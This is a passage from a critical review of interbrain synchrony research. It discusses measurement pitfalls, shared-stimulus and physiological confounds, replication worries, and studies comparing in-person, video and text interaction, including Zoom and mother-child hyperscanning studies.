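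One such choice is the length of recording to score at a time. Many EEG studies use one second. Zimmermann and colleagues found that short pieces inflate scores, and that the scores in their real recordings settled only at lengths of about five to ten seconds. The curve they fitted levels off at 0.12, whether the partners moved together or separately. In three-second pieces, people moving separately scored 0.226 and people at rest scored 0.232. A researcher who didn't know this could mistake a score of 0.23 for a sign of interaction.

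They also examined the circular correlation, a measure that Burgess had introduced to EEG hyperscanning as an improvement on the phase-locking value. The usual formula compares each wave with its average phase, but an ongoing brain wave has no stable average phase. In the simulations, moving the start of the recording by less than 4 milliseconds could therefore shift the score, and the shifts were 9 to 30 times larger than with a corrected formula. The corrected formula is stable, but its scores correlate with the phase-locking value at above 0.99, so the two measures are nearly the same.

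Using either formula, Zimmermann and colleagues found no difference in synchrony between moving together and moving separately. They were testing methods and looked at only one electrode position and one rhythm, so this is weak evidence that the pairs did not synchronise. But they chose that comparison because earlier studies led them to expect a difference.

Avendano-Diaz, Sothmann and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-brain functional connectivity*, describe a more basic problem with phase-based methods, which assume that both partners' brain waves have the same natural speed. But one person's alpha rhythm may be faster than the other's. In simulations, these differences strongly affected phase-based scores but had much less effect on a measure that compares how the strength of the waves rises and falls.

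Before researchers calculate synchrony, they have to clean and model each person's recording, and they also disagree about how to do that. The fNIRS Reproducibility Study Hub (FRESH) gave teams around the world the same two sets of recordings and asked them to test the same hypotheses however they thought best. The recordings were of individuals, not of people interacting. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025) reports the results from 38 teams, no two of which analysed the data in the same way.

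On questions about a whole group of participants, nearly 80% of the teams agreed on average, and experienced researchers agreed more. In one recording, people listened to speech, noise and silence. Of the teams that tested it, 81% found that speech activates the left auditory cortex. Only 58% found that speech activates it more than noise does, although earlier research strongly supports both findings. That is close to an even split, the lowest agreement possible on a yes-or-no question.

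Agreement was worse for individual participants. It is well established that tapping the fingers of the left hand activates the right motor cortex, but on average only 44% of the teams detected this activation in a given person. The figure was 52% for people with clean recordings and 31% for those with noisy ones. Only 48% of teams reported correcting for the number of tests they ran.

These results are partly encouraging for synchrony research, because strong group-level effects still appear under very different analyses. But synchrony researchers make all of these choices for two recordings, and then also choose channel pairs, a frequency band, a measure and a baseline.

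### Mothers and children solving puzzles

St. Clair and colleagues tested whether the effect would survive a stricter analysis. They copied the task of an earlier study in which mothers and children solved tangrams, puzzles that involve fitting flat shapes into a given outline. The 47 mothers and their 4- to 6-year-olds did this under three conditions: together, together with a short curtain that hid their faces but not their hands, and separately behind a full curtain. Each pair did each condition three times, in random order, for two minutes at a time.

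St. Clair and colleagues added sensors one centimetre from a light source to separate blood flow in the skin from blood flow in the brain. Light that travels such a short distance barely reaches beyond the scalp, so these sensors record mostly blood flow in the skin. The researchers then removed this signal from the main recordings.

The correction lowered coherence in the oxygenated signal in all three conditions, so some of the original score had come from the body and not the brain. But the difference between mother and child working together and working separately remained, and it was slightly stronger after the correction.

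The effect is small, though. Average coherence was 0.32 when mother and child worked together and 0.31 when they worked separately. When St. Clair and colleagues averaged the channels within each of four brain regions before comparing the conditions, the difference was no longer significant. Working together gave more coherence than working separately both with and without the curtain in the oxygenated signal, but only without the curtain in the deoxygenated signal.

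The study also compared the real pairs with artificial ones made by scrambling the timing of each mother's signal. The real pairs showed higher coherence across the whole head when mother and child worked together, but not when they worked separately. Scrambling is a weak control for the timing of the task. However, mother and child also started and stopped at the same moments when they worked separately, and this shared timing alone did not raise their coherence above the scrambled level.

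Other findings were shakier. Seeing each other's faces made no difference. Pairs that solved more puzzles together had higher coherence in the oxygenated signal, but in the deoxygenated signal that link disappeared when they worked without the curtain. When mother and child worked together without the curtain, pairs with more stressed mothers had lower coherence in the oxygenated signal but higher coherence in the deoxygenated one. Both signals come from the same blood in the same tissue, so at least one of these results is probably noise.

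From the comparison with scrambled signals, we can calculate that the average pair exceeded its scrambled baseline by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, depending on the signal and condition. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.35 means that about 64% of pairs scored above their own baseline and 36% below it. About 17 of the 47 mother-child pairs would then have shown no more synchrony while working together on a puzzle than a scrambled signal would.

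An effect of 0.35 is also much smaller than the 1.98 that Czeszumski and colleagues calculated. The two figures come from different comparisons and different people, so they are not directly comparable, but sample size could explain much of the gap. In a simple comparison of two conditions, a study with 11 pairs, like Cui's, would detect an effect of 0.35 only about 18% of the time. To reach significance, the effect in its sample would have to be at least 0.67, nearly double the true size. If only significant results are published, small studies will overstate the effect, and combining them won't remove the exaggeration.

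A study would need about 66 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35. The negotiation study had more, but many recent studies have fewer. For example, *Investigating interbrain synchrony under teamwork disruption* (Réveillé, Vergotte and colleagues, 2026) recorded 49 pairs to test whether disturbing a team's work changes its synchrony.

### How sound is the basic effect?

Some researchers think the field could face something like psychology's replication crisis, in which many well-known findings failed when other laboratories repeated the studies. According to Spiegeloog, a psychology magazine in Amsterdam, they warn that unclear definitions and poor controls could lead to exaggerated claims and unreliable findings. Some attempts to replicate the more specific claims have already failed. One EEG study found that eye contact strengthened synchrony between nine-month-old infants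 and their parents, but another did not reproduce the result. St. Clair and colleagues also list conflicting results on whether pairs with more synchrony cooperate better. One study found this for mothers and their children, but similar research with fathers did not, and two studies of older children found no dependable link.

Others believe the basic effect is already established. *Integrating neural, physiological, and interoceptive measures in social interaction*, a 2026 review, argues that EEG, fNIRS and fMRI all consistently show related brain activity in people who interact, and that the harder problem is interpreting it. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* describes similar brain activity in two people doing a task together as a common finding. It offers the mutual prediction hypothesis as a reason to expect this. Under that hypothesis, two people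 in the same room can usually predict each other's actions well, so their brain activity should be related.

The best-supported claim is that people's average synchrony is somewhat higher when they cooperate than when they work apart. Different laboratories have found this with several tasks and with both adults and children, and the effect remained in St. Clair and colleagues' stricter analysis. The critics have a stronger case about the effect's size, its location in the brain and the kinds of people who show it most, because those findings vary from one study to the next.

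The irreplaceability argument needs synchrony in the particular pair, not only a higher average across pairs, and research on conversation suggests that it is often missing. In *Making new connections*, a 2026 fNIRS study of about 70 pairs, people talked and then rated how connected they felt. In the default mode network, a set of brain regions active when people think about themselves and others, synchrony scores averaged 0.071 in pairs who felt connected and −0.004 in pairs who felt little connection.

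## How much synchrony comes from shared stimuli, movement and breathing?

Reliable synchrony supports the irreplaceability argument only if people's interaction causes it. Two people in the same room see and hear the same things, move at the same moments and may breathe in similar patterns. Any of these can make their brain signals match without either person affecting the other. Together with chance, such shared causes account for most of a typical synchrony score. Several experiments have found that live interaction adds a small amount, which may come from the closer attention people pay to a live partner.

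### Ways to match without interacting

In 1665 the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens described two pendulum clocks that hung from the same support and always ended up swinging in exact opposition, however he started them. Each pendulum slightly shook the support, which nudged the other pendulum. Burgess uses the clocks to explain why it is so hard to tell from a match between two rhythms what caused it. Someone could drive both pendulums by shaking the support, or one clock could push the other without being pushed back. Two unconnected clocks could also keep the same phase difference for a long time because they run at the same speed.

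When people's brain activity synchronizes in a laboratory, the common cause is usually their shared surroundings. Brains respond to a sudden sound or image in similar ways and after similar delays, so when a cup smashes, everyone in the room has a similar brain response at nearly the same time. Speech provides such sounds continuously. Syllables arrive roughly every 200 milliseconds, and the listener's auditory cortex tracks them. Speakers also hear their own voices, so both brains track the same sound during a conversation.

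Researchers can try to subtract the effect of the sound. In *Dual-MEG interbrain synchronization during turn-taking verbal interactions between mothers and children*, mothers and children took turns to imitate speech while the researchers recorded both brains with magnetoencephalography. They then used partial coherence, which removes whatever the two brain signals have in common with the sound. The same idea applied to ordinary correlations gives

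$$r_{xy\cdot s} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xs}\,r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xs}^2)(1-r_{ys}^2)}}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two brain signals and $s$ is the sound. Suppose that each brain correlates with the sound at 0.5. The sound alone would then make the two brains correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the researchers observe a correlation of 0.30, the formula leaves only 0.07. But even that 0.07 need not come from interaction, because the subtraction covers only those features of the sound that the researchers put into it. Two people who both understand a joke will respond to its meaning as well as its loudness.

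People who watch a film or hear a story separately show more similar brain responses when they are paying attention. By the arithmetic above, if each person's brain activity correlates with a sound at 0.3, the sound makes the two people's brain activity correlate at 0.09. If both listen harder and each correlates with the sound at 0.5, the correlation between them rises to 0.25 without any added communication. A lively partner probably holds people's attention better than a solitary task, so synchrony could rise during interaction for this reason alone.

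Movement can also make activity in two brains match. When two people make the same movements together, their motor areas are active at the same time. For example, guitarists who played a melody together showed phase locking at rhythms of 140 milliseconds to one second, which Hamilton and colleagues attribute to the players' shared sounds and movements. One person's movement can also drive activity in both brains, since a wave of the hand engages the waver's motor cortex and the watcher's visual cortex. *An embedded and embodied neuroscience of interpersonal synchrony*, a 2026 review, points out that in EEG, electrical signals from moving muscles can be mistaken for a link between brains.

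Heartbeat and breathing mostly affect fNIRS and fMRI, which measure blood. A heart beats every 0.3 to 1 seconds, depending on age, and a breath takes about 1.5 to 5 seconds, so researchers often try to avoid both by analysing only slower fluctuations. But heart rate also rises and falls over longer periods. Hamilton and colleagues describe a study in which people who listened to the same stories had related heart rhythms, mainly in fluctuations lasting 5 to 10 seconds. Those fluctuations fall within the band that Cui and colleagues analysed for their button-press game. Another study tracked groups of young people in New York City for several days and found that their heart rates matched both when they interacted at close quarters and when they sat through the same lecture.

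Conversation also changes breathing, because people speak while breathing out and take quick breaths between phrases. Coherence fell when St. Clair and colleagues corrected for blood flow in the scalp, so some of it comes from the body rather than from brain activity.

### Ten people who never met

Burgess showed how large the problem can be by analysing people who had no contact. He recorded the EEG of ten adults separately while they rested for a minute with their eyes open, rested for a minute with their eyes closed, and looked at 90 photographs of faces. He then analysed all 45 possible pairs as if the two people in each had been together. With 28 electrodes on each head, each pair had 784 possible connections between an electrode on one head and an electrode on the other.

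Phase locking in the alpha rhythm was significantly higher with eyes closed than with eyes open for 170 of the 784 connections, or 22%. In the theta rhythm, at four to eight cycles a second, it was higher after a face appeared than before for 145 connections. Burgess had used a correction that limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, but it couldn't remove these differences because the similarities between the recordings were real. Closing the eyes strengthens the alpha rhythm in almost everyone, and two strong, regular waves of nearly the same frequency keep a steadier phase difference than two weak, irregular ones.

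The same effect appears in ordinary quantities, where the variance of a difference is

$$\sigma_{x-y}^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Say that both people's waves have a variance of 4 and are unrelated, so the difference has a variance of 8. If both waves become more regular and their variances fall to 1, the variance of the difference falls to 2, and the waves are still unrelated. With the original variances of 4, producing the same fall would take a correlation of 0.75. So an increase in phase locking may mean that two people have become connected or that each has separately become more regular.

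In simulations with waves about as regular as those in his human recordings, Burgess found an average phase-locking value of 0.58 when the true connection was zero. One remedy he proposed was to compare conditions that match in what people see and do. The other was to switch to the circular correlation, which gave far fewer false connections in his data. But the corrected version of the circular correlation by Zimmermann and colleagues behaves almost exactly like the phase-locking value, so researchers are left mainly with matching the conditions, which is hard to do without making the interaction artificial.

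### Holroyd's challenge

In 2022 Clay Holroyd, a neuroscientist at Ghent University, developed these worries into a general critique called *Interbrain synchrony: on wavy ground*. Many researchers suspect that synchrony is a mechanism, meaning that brains interact better because their activity aligns. Holroyd's alternative was that synchrony is a by-product of the interaction. Cassioli, Bellaert and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating EEG Interbrain Synchrony*, a paper on which Holroyd is a senior author, restate his three alternative sources:

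- **entrainment**, when both brains follow the same outside signal;
- **motor-induced dependence**, when one person's behaviour drives activity in both brains, or when both people make the same movements;
- **attention-enhanced dependence**, when engagement or arousal strengthens either of the others.

They add that any real link between brains needs a physical route, as the clocks had their wooden support, and for people that route is the senses. Synchrony in the fastest brain rhythms, above 30 cycles a second, is therefore unlikely to come from interaction, because the words, glances and gestures that would have to carry it are much slower.

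Holroyd also argued that if synchrony is a mechanism, disrupting it should disrupt the interaction. Spiegeloog's *On The Same Wavelength* (2026) reproduces his illustration, in which breaking the link between two brains spoils a conversation. This test distinguishes a mechanism from a by-product because removing a by-product usually does no harm. Spectators at a tennis match turn their heads in unison, but holding one spectator's head still would not affect the game.

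Hyperscanning can't provide this test because it only records brain activity. Novembre and Iannetti argue in *Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality. Multibrain Stimulation Can* that researchers will have to stimulate both brains, and a few teams have begun to do so. The stimulation has to be precise, because a strong disturbance to one person's brain might ruin a conversation just by impairing that person's speech. A fair test would keep each brain's rhythm as strong as before and change only its timing relative to the partner's.

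### The mutual-prediction reply

Hamilton and other supporters of the mutual prediction hypothesis accept that shared surroundings produce synchrony, but argue that interaction produces some as well, through ordinary brain activity. Suppose that Anna and Ben are playing a game. Anna's brain represents her own actions with strength $p$ and Ben's expected actions with strength $q$, and Ben's brain does the same in reverse. If their actions are unrelated to each other and equally variable, the correlation between the two brains is

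$$r = \frac{2pq}{p^2+q^2}$$

When $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.8. When $q$ is 0.1, because each player largely ignores the other, it drops to about 0.2, and when $q$ is 0 it disappears. The players' brain activity can correlate even if they aren't doing the same thing at the same time, as long as each brain keeps track of both people.

The same formula also describes Holroyd's motor-induced dependence. If Anna's brain merely responds to seeing what Ben does, $q$ is above zero without any prediction. A brain that predicts a partner's action should begin to represent it before it happens, while a brain that only reacts will respond afterward. Researchers can look for this timing difference in fast recordings of clearly timed actions, but they will struggle to find it in slow blood-oxygen signals.

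Gvirts Provolovski and Perlmutter (2021), in *How Can We Prove the Causality of Interbrain Synchronization?*, answer the by-product view with experiments in which people received the same stimuli but their synchrony still depended on how they interacted. They believe that synchrony leads people to pay more attention to the interaction. Holroyd treats attention as something to control for, but if synchrony increases attention, an experiment that equalised attention might remove the effect that Gvirts Provolovski and Perlmutter want to measure.

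Cassioli and colleagues define interbrain synchrony as what remains after removing entrainment, shared movement, attention and chance. This definition could leave nothing, because partners can affect each other only through what they see, hear and feel. Subtracting every response to a partner's voice and movements would also subtract the interaction. A fairer comparison would remove signals unrelated to the partner, such as a film or a metronome, and keep those that depend on what the partner does.

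### What timing can rule out

Timing can help distinguish prediction from reaction. An unprepared response takes about 600 milliseconds, and even people who are ready and waiting for a signal take 300 to 400. The gap between turns in conversation averages only 250 milliseconds, so listeners must often be predicting when the speaker will finish and preparing a reply while they listen. But people tend to nod about 600 to 700 milliseconds after their partner does, which leaves enough time for a simple reaction.

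Hamilton and colleagues divide coordination into three ranges on this basis. Below about half a second, it probably requires prediction. Between half a second and five seconds, it could consist mainly of responses. Above five seconds, it is more likely to involve a sustained process, such as two people gradually settling on the same topic, but it can also come from a slowly changing shared environment.

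The argument works for actions such as speaking or pressing a key, but only if there is no outside beat to follow. It doesn't work for fast brain waves alone. An alpha cycle lasts about a tenth of a second, and Burgess found changes in alpha phase locking between people who had never met.

In a study of pairs who imitated each other's hand movements, synchrony in a motor rhythm of around ten cycles a second depended on whether the movements were in time with each other, not on whether one person was copying the other. This fits mutual prediction, since partners have to anticipate each other to stay in time. But when people move in time, their motor areas are also active at the same moments, so shared movement could explain the synchrony too.

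Synchrony tends to be strongest at slow timescales, where timing does least to rule out other explanations. In the mice, it was stronger in fluctuations longer than 60 seconds than in those shorter than 10 seconds. In pairs of fruit bats that shared a space, it was strongest at timescales above about 10 seconds. Hamilton and colleagues think that slow coordination may also matter more for outcomes such as learning and therapy. However, people who watch films alone also show reliable similarities at timescales of one to ten seconds, so slow effects can be strong without interaction.

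### A puzzle, a film and a tower of blocks

The best way to separate the causes is to give the same people several activities that share some features and not others. In *Putting our heads together* (2018), Fishburn and colleagues used four:

| Activity | Partners move the pieces | Partners see the same events at the same time | Partners work together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a puzzle together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
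| Solving the same puzzle separately | Yes | No | No |
| Watching others solve the puzzle | No | Yes | No |
| Watching a film together | No | Yes | No |

Solving the puzzle together produced the most synchrony. The effect appeared in the inferior and middle frontal gyri, two regions towards the side of the forehead. Handling puzzle pieces can't fully explain it, because people also did that when they worked separately. Watching the same thing together can't fully explain it either.

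But no activity in the table combines movement with shared timing while leaving out cooperation. People who solve a puzzle separately place their pieces at different moments, while partners who solve it together see each piece go in at the same time and often move just before or after each other. *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses* simulated pairs of brains that responded to images. When the timing stayed the same but the images each brain responded to changed, synchrony fell only slightly. Changing the timing would have a much stronger effect, so some of the extra synchrony between partners who solve a puzzle together could come from events that happen to both people at once.

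Carollo, Bizzego and colleagues (2025), in *Interpersonal neural synchrony across levels of interpersonal closeness and social interactivity*, ran a much larger comparison of activities with 142 dyads, made up of 70 pairs of close friends, 39 couples and 33 mothers with their five-year-old children. Each pair watched a three-minute wordless animated film, played Jenga cooperatively for five minutes and talked freely for five minutes, in random order. The researchers used fNIRS to record signals from the inferior frontal gyrus and temporo-parietal junction on both sides of the brain, and analysed the first three minutes of each activity.

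Averaged over all regions, synchrony was highest during the film, followed by Jenga and then conversation. The researchers had expected the reverse order, because talking involves the most interaction. The differences were small, at 0.03 standard deviations between film and Jenga and 0.17 between film and conversation. Even the smaller one was statistically significant because the analysis included more than 70,000 scores. The type of activity accounted for about 1% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

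Jenga did produce the most synchrony between the left inferior frontal gyri of both partners, and between that region in one partner and the right temporo-parietal junction in the other. That fits Fishburn's finding that joint work produces more synchrony in frontal regions than watching does. Conversation produced the least synchrony, or tied for the least, in every combination of regions.

Pairs scored higher when they silently watched a cartoon than when they talked, which is awkward for anyone who treats synchrony as a measure of human connection. This does not show that talking adds nothing, because Carollo and colleagues compared the real pairs' scores without subtracting a surrogate baseline for each activity. People who watch the same film will match to some extent even if they never meet. In an invented example, real pairs might score 0.330 during the film and 0.328 during conversation,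 while surrogate pairs score 0.325 and 0.318. The film would have the higher score, but being with a real partner would add 0.010 during conversation and only 0.005 during the film.

Carollo and colleagues predicted the most synchrony between mothers and children, then couples, then friends. Instead, friends and couples scored about the same, with friends 0.42 and couples 0.33 standard deviations above mothers and children. The researchers suggest that people who know each other very well may need less coordination, and that young children's brains are still developing. But the team recorded the adult pairs in Italy and the mothers and children in Austria, with a different model of fNIRS device and a different arrangement of sensors. So we can't tell from this study whether closeness lowers synchrony.

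### Replaying a conversation

Schwartz, Carmel and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-brain processes during Live and Represented social moments*, kept the sights and sounds similar while removing the interaction. They recorded EEG from mothers and their adolescent children as they talked freely, and then had each pair watch a replay of their interaction in separate rooms. Synchrony between frontal and temporal areas was greater during the live exchange than during the replay, so the footage alone did not account for all of the synchrony in the live exchange.

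Synchrony in the two situations was related, and pairs whose behaviour was better coordinated showed more of it in both. A second study with unfamiliar adults found similar links. Schwartz and colleagues think that shared experiences leave behind a synchrony that people can reactivate later. A simpler possibility is that a lively, well-coordinated exchange also makes a more engaging video, which two viewers will follow more closely. Showing the recordings to strangers would help decide between these explanations. If strangers' brains matched as well as those of the people in the video, the result could be explained without memory or relationship.

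A live conversation also differs from a replay because people speak and move their faces, which disturbs EEG recordings, and are probably more alert when they have to answer. Greater synchrony in person is therefore good evidence that the footage was not the only cause, but weaker evidence that the brains were influencing each other in some special way.

In *Dynamics in interbrain synchronization while playing a piano* (2023), 13 pairs of pianists played duets. One member of each pair secretly worked with the researchers and deliberately played out of time. Coordination broke down as intended, but synchrony between the players' brains rose in the theta rhythm and the slower delta rhythm. If synchrony simply reflected two people making the same movements together, it should have fallen. The researchers asked whether it reflects the extra mental control that players need when coordination gets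 harder. It might also have risen because both pianists heard the duet go wrong at the same moment. Burgess found that a face on a screen was enough to raise theta phase locking between strangers, and a sudden mistake could do the same.

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) used fMRI to record pairs of people talking freely. Coupling was strongest in areas associated with social cognition, and conversation engaged processes that passive listening did not. If the sound of the voices were the only cause, coupling should have been strongest in areas that process sound. But this doesn't rule out a shared stimulus, because people who watch the same film separately also have more similar brain activity when they interpret it the same way.

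### Controls that would settle it

Cassioli and colleagues propose testing every pair on the same task in three conditions. In the first, the two people work in isolation but receive identical material at the same moment on separate screens, which would add the shared timing missing from Fishburn's separate puzzles. In the second, they sit together and watch other people do the task. In the third, they do it together. Synchrony due to interaction should be highest in the third condition. One detail is doubtful, because the observers may discuss what they see, which is already an interaction.

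The researchers also recommend tracking arousal throughout by measuring heart rate, pupil size or sweating, because cooperation is likely to hold people's attention better than the other conditions. They acknowledge that comparing conditions isn't enough to rule out attention as an explanation. For EEG, they advise collecting about 55 seconds of clean data per condition to detect a modest effect, and rotating the equipment to cancel out hardware errors. They suggest 55 pairs to detect a medium difference between conditions, which is correct for a test that looks only for an increase in synchrony. A test for a change in either direction would need about 68 pairs.

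An fNIRS study would also need sensors for scalp blood flow and a record of each person's breathing. Surrogate pairs should share the timing of events as well as the task. Even a perfectly controlled recording would not show whether synchrony has any effect, so researchers would still need Holroyd's test of whether disrupting synchrony spoils the interaction.

Each of the experiments above had some of these controls, but none had all of them. Carollo's real pairs synchronised more than surrogate pairs who had done the same activity, by 0.17 to 0.32 standard deviations depending on the brain regions. At that size, a randomly chosen real score would be higher than a randomly chosen surrogate score about 55 to 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The small difference that St. Clair and colleagues found between working together and working apart remained after their scalp correction.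 Schwartz's pairs synchronised more in person than when they watched the replay. In all three studies, people may simply have paid closer attention when they had a partner in front of them.

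## Is synchrony weaker when people meet by video or text than in person?

The third premise of the irreplaceability argument is that synchrony needs a human partner, and perhaps one in the same room. Several laboratories have tested whether co-presence is necessary by recording pairs who talk, text or play games from separate places. These pairs also synchronise, though it is less clear how much synchrony they lose by being apart. Mothers and their adolescent children show more synchrony in person, but the results for adults depend on the task, the relationship and the frequency band.

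### Sharing a room is not enough

*Two-Person Neuroscience and Naturalistic Social Communication* summarises a 2012 study in which Jiang and colleagues used fNIRS to record ten pairs of people in four situations. The partners had a conversation or one of them gave a monologue, either face to face or back to back. Synchrony in the inferior frontal cortex increased during face-to-face conversation but not in the other three situations. Jiang and colleagues concluded that face-to-face talk is distinctive because people take turns and combine what they see with what they hear.

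The partners sat together in all four situations, so the experiment doesn't test co-presence. They could see each other during the face-to-face monologue, and synchrony still did not increase. If synchrony requires people to see each other and take turns, a video call allows both. The sample was also small, with only ten pairs. Pérez and colleagues later found synchrony in the EEG of people who talked in the same space without seeing each other.

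Lai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a shared room more directly in *Conditions for Inter-brain Synchronization in Remote Communication*. They recorded EEG from 11 pairs of acquaintances, who discussed Aesop's fables for three minutes at a time, either face to face or over a video link between rooms 12 metres apart. The pairs also rested in silence, once in the same room facing blank walls and once in separate rooms.

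At rest, the average phase-locking value in the alpha rhythm was 0.0239 in both settings, no higher than when the researchers mismatched the timing of the two recordings. It was 0.0261 when the partners talked face to face and 0.0257 when they talked over the video link. Sitting silently in the same room therefore made no measurable difference to synchrony, and conversation raised it almost as much over video as in person.

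### Synchrony at a distance

Texting gives people far fewer social cues than video. In *Generation WhatsApp*, 65 mothers and their adolescent children, aged about 12 on average, twice spent three minutes planning something enjoyable, such as a camping trip. They talked once while sitting half a metre apart and once by typing messages from adjacent rooms. The researchers scored synchrony in the beta rhythm, at about 14 to 30 cycles a second. Their phase measure excludes signals exactly in step with each other, because shared electrical noise usually produces such signals.

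Real pairs showed more synchrony than surrogate pairs, made up of people who never interacted with each other, both when texting and when talking. We calculate from the published statistics that the gap was about 1.4 standard deviations for texting and 1.3 for talking.

The cause is less certain. The increase was similar across all 36 combinations of brain regions tested. A general cause, such as both partners becoming alert at the same moments, would explain that at least as well as a connection between particular regions. Real texting partners also read the same messages at nearly the same time, so shared events could produce some of the gap. Both problems also affect the face-to-face result.

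Wikström and colleagues (2022) recorded brain activity in 42 people who played a cooperative game in pairs, from separate places and without speaking. The partners had different roles. Synchrony was higher between real partners than between mismatched players. Gumilar and colleagues (2021) compared 12 pairs of strangers in real and virtual settings, and found that people could synchronise when they met as avatars in virtual reality.

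*Pseudo‐mutual gazing enhances interbrain synchrony during remote joint attention tasking* (Chuang and Hsu, 2023) tested 29 pairs who sat at the same table behind computer screens, unable to talk or see each other's faces. Their only contact was two moving dots, which used eye tracking to show each player where the other was looking while they searched a grid for playing-card values. Phase locking at low frequencies changed depending on whether they cooperated, competed or took turns to play and watch.

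To score a point in the cooperative version, both players had to look at the same target for 0.7 seconds, so they held their eyes still at the same moments. The researchers' comparison with mismatched players can't remove the effect of that shared timing.

### Mothers and their children on video

The 2022 study that Greenberg cites in her column compared face-to-face and video conversation in 62 mothers and their children, aged 10 to 14. Face-to-face conversation produced nine significant links between the two brains in the beta rhythm, mainly between frontal and temporal areas, while video conversation produced one.

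Counting significant links can make a small difference look large. Suppose a link counts as significant only if its score is above 0.100, and nine links each score 0.105 in person and 0.095 by video. The count would be nine in person and zero by video, although each link is only about 10% weaker by video.

The texting study shows that differences of this size are realistic. Eight of the 16 links between frontal and temporal areas were significantly stronger in person. Their average score was 0.108 in person and 0.097 by text, a difference of 11%. Video preserves the face and voice, which texting removes, so video is unlikely to weaken the same links far more than texting does.

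Across all 16 links, the advantage of meeting in person was about 0.47 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 68% of pairs synchronised more in person, and 32% synchronised at least as much by text. The two studies may not be fully independent, because some families may have taken part in both. Largely the same researchers recruited similar numbers of pairs for each study, and the children's average ages were 12.26 and 12.28.

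News reports turned the 2022 result into a claim about harm. Neuroscience News and Medical Xpress (2023) both published a University of Montreal press release under the headline *Technologically Assisted Communication May Impair Brain Development*. In it, Guillaume Dumas, one of the researchers, warns that losing this synchrony would have "life-long" effects on how children's thinking develops, especially the abilities they need for social interaction. He also questions whether online education is appropriate for teenagers.

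The study recorded two short conversations per family and did not follow the children afterwards, so it did not measure their development. Dumas acknowledges in the same press release that the full effects of online education won't be known for 10 to 20 years. His prediction also depends on synchrony causing social development, which a comparison of video with face-to-face conversation can't show.

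The paper's abstract is more cautious than the headline. It calls for further research into whether social technology might impair brain maturation, and it reports that mothers and children behaved about as sociably by video as in person. A parent who reads that a video call with a grandmother may impair a child's brain would get the opposite impression.

### Adults on Zoom

In *Virtual (Zoom) Interactions Alter Conversational Behavior and Interbrain Coherence*, Balters, Miller and colleagues (2023) studied 36 pairs of adults who didn't know each other. Each pair met either in person or on Zoom and wore fNIRS sensors while they solved a problem, came up with a creative idea and shared emotions. Stanford Medicine (2023) reports that in-person pairs had the most coherence when they shared emotions, while Zoom pairs had more during the problem-solving and creative tasks.

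In-person pairs did not score higher on all three tasks, as they should have if being in the same room simply increased synchrony. Being in the same room may matter more when people share feelings, which would fit therapists' concerns better than teachers'. But each pair used only one medium, so some of the difference may come from which pairs happened to meet on Zoom.

Balters and colleagues also asked partners to spend two minutes expressing appreciation for each other. Coherence then rose in many regions associated with social thinking, and Medical Xpress reports that both the in-person and the Zoom pairs felt more connected afterwards. The exercise narrowed the difference in synchrony between the two groups. What partners say to each other may therefore matter at least as much as whether they meet in person.

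*Love in the time of Zoom* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared romantic couples with friends. The abstract reports 72 dyads, but the methods section describes 72 students in 36 dyads, made up of 18 couples and 18 pairs of friends. The statistics confirm the smaller number. The paper also describes the friends as opposite-sex pairs in the methods section but as same-sex pairs in the discussion.

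Each pair spent five minutes planning an outing in person and, on another day, five minutes planning one by video. Wu and colleagues subtracted each pair's coherence at rest from its coherence during conversation, so a negative score means that coherence was lower while the partners talked than while they rested. The table shows the averages for two frequency bands in the prefrontal cortex.

| | Cycles of 11–12 seconds, in person | Cycles of 11–12 seconds, by video | Cycles of 22–26 seconds, in person | Cycles of 22–26 seconds, by video |
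|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couples | 0.007 | −0.005 | −0.049 | 0.022 |
| Friends | −0.022 | 0.023 | 0.025 | −0.046 |

In the faster band, couples showed more synchrony in person and friends showed more by video. In the slower band, the pattern reversed. Averaged over couples and friends, synchrony in the faster band was significantly higher by video than in person. In the slower band, it averaged −0.012 both in person and by video.

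Wu and colleagues had predicted the pattern in the faster band. They suggest that couples rely on gaze, posture and touch, which work best in person, while friends rely more on words, which video transmits well. To explain the reversal, they propose that slower synchrony takes over when people lose their usual cues. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and an account that can fit a difference in either direction is hard to disprove.

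They also chose the two bands by running the same test on 1,444 combinations of channels and keeping the frequencies with the strongest results. They then tested the pattern again in the same recordings. A check with randomly re-matched partners limits the chance that the patterns are pure noise, but the scores in the table probably exaggerate their strength. The faster band is also close to the frequency of slow blood-pressure waves, so some of the signal may not come from the brain.

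### What else changes when people meet on a screen

Even a dependable in-person advantage would not show that co-presence causes it, because a video call changes several other things at the same time.

**Gaze** differs over video because webcams usually sit above the screen, so people who look at their partner's eyes appear to look down. In *Separable processes for live "in-person" and live "zoom-like" faces*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had 14 pairs look at each other in silence, either through a pane of glass or on 24-inch monitors showing a live image of the partner's face at the same apparent size. The cameras were above the monitors, and each person sat 70 centimetres from the screen. If the partner's eyes appeared in the middle of the screen, the camera was about 17 centimetres higher, and each person would have seemed to look about 14 degrees below the other's eyes.

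When partners saw each other through the glass rather than on monitors, they looked at each other's faces for longer and had wider pupils, a sign of greater arousal. Coherence between their parietal cortices, in an area that helps direct attention, was also higher (p = 0.028). Mismatched partners showed no such difference. But the partners sat across the same table in both conditions, with the monitors between them, so the direct view must have made the difference, not co-presence. It may have allowed real eye contact or shown small facial movements more clearly.

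The university's news story, *Zooming in on our brains on Zoom* (Hathaway, 2023), misdescribed the experiment as a comparison between two people "engaged in conversation" and people talking on Zoom. Zhao and colleagues had told their participants not to talk and to keep their faces as neutral as possible. Their result is about people staring at each other in silence, which people seldom do for long on a video call.

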